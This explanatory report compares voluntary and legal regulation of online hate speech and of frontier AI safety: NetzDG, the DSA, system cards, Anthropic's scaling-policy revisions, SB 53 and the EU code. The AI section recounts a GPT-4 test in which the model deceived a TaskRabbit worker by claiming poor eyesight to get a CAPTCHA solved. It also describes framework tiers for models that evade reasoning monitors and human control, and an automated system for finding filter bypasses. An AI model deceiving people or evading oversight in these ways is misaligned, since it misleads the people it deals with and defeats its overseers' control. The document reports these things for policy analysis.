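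These results and the earlier ones can both be right. NetzDG required action only after a complaint, and users never report most hateful tweets. It also didn't cover the many tweets that broke Twitter's rules but were legal in Germany. The earlier studies found only a small improvement, so most hateful tweets could still have stayed online. The effect may also have faded between 2018 and 2022 as companies learned that the regulator rarely fined anyone. Civil society groups interviewed for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* thought the law had done little to make online hate less common or less visible.

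Tonneau and colleagues also estimated what better moderation would cost. Software could not reliably decide which tweets were hateful, but it could rank them well enough for people to review the most likely cases first. Cutting users' exposure to hateful tweets in German by 80 per cent would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum NetzDG fine. They conclude that such fines are high enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them.

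If a company cares only about the fine, spending $21 million to avoid a €50 million penalty makes sense only when the yearly chance of being fined is about 40 per cent or higher. Up to that time, the regulator had issued fines for faulty reports and missing complaint channels. A company could avoid those by correcting its reports and adding the channels, which costs much less than hiring reviewers.

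### Did platforms delete lawful posts?

Critics of NetzDG predicted that cautious companies would delete anything doubtful, because the law punished them for leaving illegal posts up but not for removing legal ones. The first reports do not fit this prediction well, because the companies rejected most complaints. Echikson and Knodt concluded that the law had not led companies to "take down, ask later".

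The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) is the critics' main evidence. Researchers collected nearly 1.3 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in summer 2023, and recorded which ones disappeared. Legal experts then judged whether the deleted comments were lawful.

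| | Comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The think tank suggests that companies' fear of a NetzDG fine could explain why high shares of the comments deleted in Germany were legal. But the researchers could not tell whether a comment had been deleted by the platform, the page's owner or the person who wrote it. Platforms may also remove legal spam and insults. But more than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion, so spam does not explain most of the deletions.

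The deletion rates only partly support the critics. Comments on YouTube disappeared most often in Germany, but comments on Facebook disappeared half as often there as in France, which had no equivalent law. The share of deleted comments that were legal is also a poor measure of excessive removal, because it would rise if the law deterred users from posting illegal comments.

The Twitter studies looked for signs that people had stopped speaking freely. Andres and Slivko found no change in tweets on other topics. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the most toxic users and AfD followers posted more tweets about refugees after the law, though the toxic users also mentioned freedom of speech more often. The four platforms first covered by the law gained about 8 per cent more users in Germany, compared with other websites and other countries. The law evidently did not drive people away in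 large numbers, but these findings don't show how many posts companies removed by mistake. In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) acknowledge that deletion may distort online debate and suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead.

### The EU's voluntary code on hate speech

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct with the European Commission. They promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary. Other companies joined later. A company that broke its promise faced bad publicity but no fine.

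The Commission checked the results by having civil society groups in many EU countries report posts for several weeks and record what happened:

| Period of the check | Reported posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| Spring 2017 | 59% | 51% |
| Late 2017 | 70% | 82% |
| Late 2018 | 72% | 89% |
| Late 2019 | 71% | 90% |
| Spring 2021 | 63% | 81% |
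| Spring 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The removal rate more than doubled within about a year without an EU law, though the threat of one probably contributed. After the poor first result, the justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned the companies that they had to improve quickly to show that a voluntary approach could work. Germany published its bill three months later.

In Germany, the average removal rate for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube rose from 52 per cent in the first check to 100 per cent in the third. Echikson and Knodt warn against reading much into this, because the last figure covers just over 200 posts reported by two accredited organisations. Parliament had also passed NetzDG by the third check, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the code and how much from the law. NetzDG explains less of the improvement in other countries, although companies that hired moderators for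 Germany may have improved their procedures everywhere.

The Commission proposed a binding law in December 2020, and the EU was close to adopting it when the companies recorded their slowest reviews since 2017. If fear of legislation had been driving their efforts, they should have been trying hardest then. Perhaps the threat of a law stops motivating companies once the law is certain, because good behaviour can no longer prevent it.

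The 70 per cent removal rate under the EU code also does not show that voluntary moderation worked better than NetzDG, where rates were 11 to 27 per cent, because the two rates cover different kinds of reports. For the EU's checks, trained organisations reported posts they believed to be illegal. Under NetzDG, anyone could complain, and many people complained about posts that were merely offensive. Tonneau and colleagues counted hateful tweets whether or not anyone had reported them, so only their figures are much of a guide to what users see.

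### How X and Meta changed their policies

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed many of its moderators and later renamed it X. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed users who had posted hateful tweets that autumn. The share of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase and then tended to stay above its earlier peak. The total volume of hateful tweets also rose, while the volume of tweets in a baseline sample stayed about the same. Some of the rise may have come from users testing the new owner's limits, and the study ended too soon to show how long the increase lasted.

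In May 2023 Twitter left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, whose signatories had promised, among other things, to cut off advertising money from disinformation, work with fact-checkers and give researchers data. It faced no legal penalty for leaving. The company stayed in the hate-speech code, and in January 2025 it signed a revised version along with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and others.

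On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead. It would use automated scanning mainly for illegal content and the most serious violations, and wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for example by allowing users to describe people as mentally ill because of their sexual orientation.

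Meta kept using fact-checkers outside the United States for the time being, but its new hateful-conduct rules applied worldwide, including in the EU. European law still required Meta to deal with reports of illegal posts, so Europeans lost protection mainly against abuse that is legal but that Facebook had previously banned.

The effect on users is hard to measure. Meta reported that it had halved its mistaken removals in the United States and that rule-breaking posts had become only slightly more common, if at all. The second claim is weak evidence about hate, because posts Meta no longer bans do not count as violations. Voluntary policies can last, since Meta had kept the old rules for years through several changes of government, but it rewrote them within weeks of an American election, without public consultation.

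The prospect of legal force can also make firms promise less, because they have less reason to sign an ambitious pledge if someone will check it. The Commission planned to make the disinformation code part of its new legal framework from July 2025, which would subject signatories' commitments to independent audits. Before that happened, Google told the Commission that it would not add the fact-checks envisaged in the code to its search results or YouTube videos.

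### What the Digital Services Act has added

The Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to the rest in February 2024, largely replacing NetzDG. Platforms must offer easy ways to report illegal content, handle complaints about their decisions, and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, as HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, explains. The DSA sets no general 24-hour deadline, and each member state still decides what is illegal. The largest platforms can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

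Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess each year how their services could spread illegal content or harm users' rights, and take steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check their work. The first assessments became public in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups complained that the assessments described the companies' safeguards at length but gave little data on whether they worked. The coalition also said the assessments focused more on what users post than on how the platforms' own recommendation systems spread it.

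The DSA also introduced a public database of moderation decisions. Whenever a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the user a reason and send a record to the Commission. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Amaury Trujillo and colleagues analysed 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They found that many records were inconsistent with the companies' own transparency reports, with X having the most inconsistencies. The platforms attributed nearly all their decisions to their own terms of service and very few to illegality, much as they had under NetzDG. The database does not record posts that a platform decided to leave up, so it cannot show how much illegal content remains.

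Organisations that test the reporting systems have found that results depend heavily on who reports a post. According to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85 per cent of illegal posts that expert bodies reported through special channels. When ordinary users reported illegal posts, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess them. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80 per cent of the posts up, so it would have scored very well if judged only on meeting a deadline. The gap between experts and ordinary users is another reason to doubt the high removal rates under the 2016 code, which came largely from reports by specialist organisations.

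The Commission has so far found transparency duties easier to enforce than those on illegal content. It opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The fine, the first under the DSA, was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers. Tonneau and colleagues note that a separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still under way in 2026. That January, the Commission also began investigating images made by X's chatbot, Grok.

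In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made people go through unnecessary steps to report illegal content, and used designs that could confuse or discourage them. Meta denied breaking the law. The case resembles the one that led to Facebook's fine under German law six years earlier, in which the company hid its complaint form in its Help Center.

The DSA has also met political resistance that no voluntary code attracted. In December 2025 the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the law, and the two leaders of HateAid. X can leave a voluntary code by announcing its withdrawal, but it remains subject to the DSA as long as it has a large European audience and the EU keeps the law.

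## AI system cards and safety frameworks before the law required them

Large AI developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A system card accompanies an AI model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A frontier safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies produced both for years before any law required them, and during that time they faced no legal penalty for publishing late, publishing little or changing their promises.

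### From model cards to system cards

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that would give a model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people. One of their two examples was Perspective, the Google software that researchers later used to score German tweets. The card showed that the first version had worked badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a problem that a single figure for average accuracy would have hidden, and that a later version did better.

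OpenAI tried a different safeguard in February 2019. It announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released larger and larger versions over nine months while researchers studied them, and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had already built and released a copy for about $50,000 in computing costs, so withholding the model could delay its spread only until someone else built one.

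OpenAI began writing system cards in 2022, with its image generator DALL-E 2. The new name reflected the cards' wider scope, which included the filters and usage rules around a model. The card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to about 60 pages. It described tests in which outside researchers checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found that it could not. In one test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

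A good system card describes which dangers the developer looked for, how hard it tried to bring them out, and what it changed before release. Outsiders could not have learned this by using the finished product. The developer still chooses the tests and decides what to publish.

Test results have occasionally changed a release. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and released a successor with more safeguards to the public in June. California and the EU had begun to require some disclosure by then, but Anthropic held the model back voluntarily.

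### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on capabilities and risks. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

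In May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of the signatories, Mistral, from France, and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

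Neither set of commitments carried a penalty or appointed anyone to check.

### How much the companies disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did some of that checking. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for anything each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

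The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores were lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information on risks with the government.

These figures measure public evidence, and a company's actual conduct may be better or worse than that evidence suggests. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything. A company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how, so a zero for weight security could mean either poor security or sensible secrecy. The scoring could also be generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that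 produced either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even where the same company did something else that undermined it.

The scores also do not show what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers.

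A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile from 100 indicators covering a model's training data, computing power, risks and effects on society. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, partly because the researchers added stricter indicators and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But Meta's score roughly halved after it released Llama 4 without the kind of technical report it had published before. Meta had once led the index, so its fall suggests that transparency had not become a settled habit.

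### Late and missing cards in 2025

Three prominent models appeared without a card in less than four months.

| Model | Public release | Card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | An adviser said xAI had run tests for dangerous capabilities |

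Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and would publish a card once the model was generally available. But within days it had opened the "experimental" version to all users of its free app. Critics said the eventual card lacked detail. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, and GPT-4.1 was weaker than some of OpenAI's own models. The exemption is still awkward, because each company decides for itself which of its models are covered.

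xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul ones, but those asked for a framework and general transparency, with no deadline for reporting on each model. If xAI ran the tests, it had the safeguard inside the company, but for six weeks nobody outside could judge the results.

The voluntary AI commitments were as open to interpretation as the discrimination law that Lauren Edelman studied. Companies were competing to release models quickly, and words such as "frontier" and "experimental" let them publish when it suited them.

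### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a listed capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that Anthropic would pause training or deployment if the safeguards weren't ready.

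The policy affected how Anthropic acted. In May 2025 the company switched on its third level of safeguards, including filters to block help with biological weapons, as the policy required for its more capable models. It also reviewed its own compliance and, after the first year, admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These admissions suggest that it didn't treat the policy as mere publicity.

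But Anthropic could also rewrite a rule it found difficult. After the late tests, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. In the month it activated the third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause before dropping it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause through the policy's early versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was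 unconditional.

### Why version 3.0 dropped the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main reason for the new version was competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a free-rider problem, though Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen.

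Its other reasons concerned the rules themselves. Anthropic (2026) said it had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say they were safe, though the results did not prove they were dangerous. A slower laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

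The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would defeat the purpose.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the required safeguards are not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general duty to pause |
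| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Report on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Public list of safety goals | Not required | Required, but the goals are not binding |

Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, at first disliked the change. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have alarmed governments, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less notice. They also feared that companies which had copied Anthropic's framework would drop the promise too, without adopting the new reports.

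On closer reading they became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic had not removed any existing safeguards. Its new Risk Reports would also cover some models it used only internally, and would explain its decisions to proceed, which no other developer did in a structured way. Their main remaining worry was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

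Their argument that the promise was never very credible is reasonable, but it also counts against voluntary promises in general. The old rules worked while they were easy to follow. Anthropic removed the pause commitment, the part that might have made it lose its position in the industry, before it ever had to pause. The commitment had stood for 29 months, but its value depended on its still being in force when a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards were not ready.

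Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the duty to make the case. The timing was awkward. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the policy did not require one.

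### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July it agreed to disclose in general terms what it had cut from the public reports. The same revision narrowed the group entitled to see a completely uncut report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

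Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires the company to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could automate top-level research, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must also delay if every rival with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. The policy requires no delay in a close race against careless rivals, the case that worries most critics.

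### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has called for pauses in AI development. One of the 37 indicators in its index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute chose the indicators and the evidence, but seven outside experts gave the grades. Like Wang and colleagues, they worked mostly from public documents. They also used a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered.

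| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The last column covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and a reviewer who thinks nobody should build such systems yet will tend to grade it harshly. The companies' ranking is more informative than their letter grades. Anthropic came first even though the reviewers wanted it to restore its promise to pause. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded six months earlier, four got a lower overall grade and only Meta got a higher one.

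The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Over roughly the same period, the promises in those documents became weaker. The threat of regulation may explain the extra detail, since the coming laws concerned documents. It is less likely to explain the weaker promises, which Anthropic blamed on competition and the lack of stronger laws.

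### The first threshold under the new policy

The new policy was soon tested on its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic defines such a speedup partly as doubling the rate of progress. If a year's progress had been equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, equivalent to using 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined an uncut version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR's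 researchers calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures, although most of them leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

This was much closer scrutiny than any system card had received, and it depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could remove confidential material from what METR published. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible safety concern, but withholding the material also protects a commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which mattered more.

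On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market flotation, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since a card covers one model and the filing described the company's overall rate of progress, but someone who read only the card would have missed the more important news.

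Before 2026, if Anthropic had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, it would in principle have had to pause. Now doing so commits the company to security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and externally reviewed reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met at least one related goal nearly three months early. By October, it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, and by its own assessment the system matched or beat the outsiders it pays to find such flaws.

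On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that a company can still be willing to act after it abandons a written commitment. Outside pressure may also have played a part. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters earlier that month and a statement from a coalition of critics that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay does not seem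 to have worried investors, as the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still called a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but asked for laws to slow it down (Amodei, 2026). One proposal would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version of this rule.

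## AI safety frameworks under California and EU law

California and EU laws build on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice describes how they can do so. Neither California nor the EU has imposed a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed.

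### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

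A risk is catastrophic under the act if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

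The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response and how it protects unreleased model weights. The act leaves these decisions to the company, which can set a high threshold, describe light safeguards and still comply. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

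This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for three months before release, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both test for two months, only the first breaks the law. Google may have reasoned similarly about fact-checks under the EU's disinformation code.

A reasonable argument for this design is that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball has made this argument, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the standards but objects to letting the regulated companies do it. One alternative is the system for American companies' accounting rules, which an expert non-profit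 writes under the oversight of a federal regulator.

SB 53 allows companies to abandon safety commitments but makes it harder to do so unnoticed. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued in December 2025 that the law would stop developers from abandoning commitments "quietly" (Anthropic).

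Developers must also publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as that report. The late cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 would probably have broken this rule, if it had existed in 2025 and the models were large enough. But each developer defines "substantially modified" in its own framework. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the risk tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

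Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. In July 2025, legislators also added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, then later removed it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. Under the final act, large developers only have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A much tougher bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois has since approved a law that requires outside evaluation.

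### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission published an optional code of practice a month earlier. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, still have to show this in some other way.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
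| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission |
| Main risks | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The developer | The developer, for each of the four main risks |
| Report on each model | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
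| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than California's, and regulators see more information than the public does. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must define measurable capability levels, called tiers, for each main risk. METR (2025) has published a template based on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, with sample wording and blanks for companies to fill in. METR warns that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The danger of a legal deadline is that a company in a hurry could copy most of the template, though a small developer might write something worse without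 it.

### Anthropic's legal and voluntary frameworks

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, days before the act took effect, rather than using its existing Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. It described the older policy as voluntary and as its view of best practice, which might go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

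The table compares the risks the four documents cover. Anthropic's columns are based on its July 2026 summary, and the last column is based on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Anthropic, legal | Anthropic, voluntary | OpenAI, legal | OpenAI, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered | Has a threshold | Three tiers | Two danger levels |
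| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | No threshold | Covered, but little tested | Under study |
| Cyberattacks | Covered | No threshold | Three tiers | Two danger levels |
| Automated AI research | Not listed separately | Has a threshold | Part of loss of control | Two danger levels |
| Loss of control | Covered, with sabotage | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | No category of its own |
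| Harmful manipulation | Added by July 2026 | No threshold | Covered, but no tiers | Not covered |

The legal documents cover a wider range of risks than the voluntary ones. Only the legal documents address harmful manipulation, such as using AI to interfere in an election. They include it because of the EU's code, since SB 53 doesn't mention it. The mandate seems to have made both companies consider a risk they had left out of their voluntary frameworks.

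A framework that lists more risks does not necessarily have stronger safeguards. Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and says the legal framework defines risk tiers without committing the company to specific safeguards at each tier. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy, which SB 53 did not require it to follow.

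Separating the documents mattered less in that case than it might seem, because SB 53 would have let Anthropic drop the promise from a legal framework too, as long as it published its reasons, which it did anyway. Companies also have an innocent reason to keep a detailed policy legally unenforceable. If every slip like Anthropic's late round of tests could cost $1 million, a company might set itself looser deadlines or stop admitting its mistakes.

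The voluntary policies are also partly subject to the law. SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### OpenAI's two frameworks, risk by risk

OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and says the newer document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties (OpenAI (2026)).

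The two frameworks differ little on biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the definitions of the voluntary framework's two danger levels, High and Critical, almost word for word as tiers 2 and 3. A model is in tier 2 for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is in tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people. For cyberattacks, a model is in tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

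The legal framework adds more on loss of control, which it divides into tiers. A tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. A tier 2 model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. But OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself, and says they may change substantially.

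Its treatment of manipulation is also exploratory and has no tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible, because each message in an influence campaign can look harmless on its own. The EU's code still calls for tiers for this risk. OpenAI describes the public document as a summary of what it prepares for the EU, so a fuller version may include tiers.

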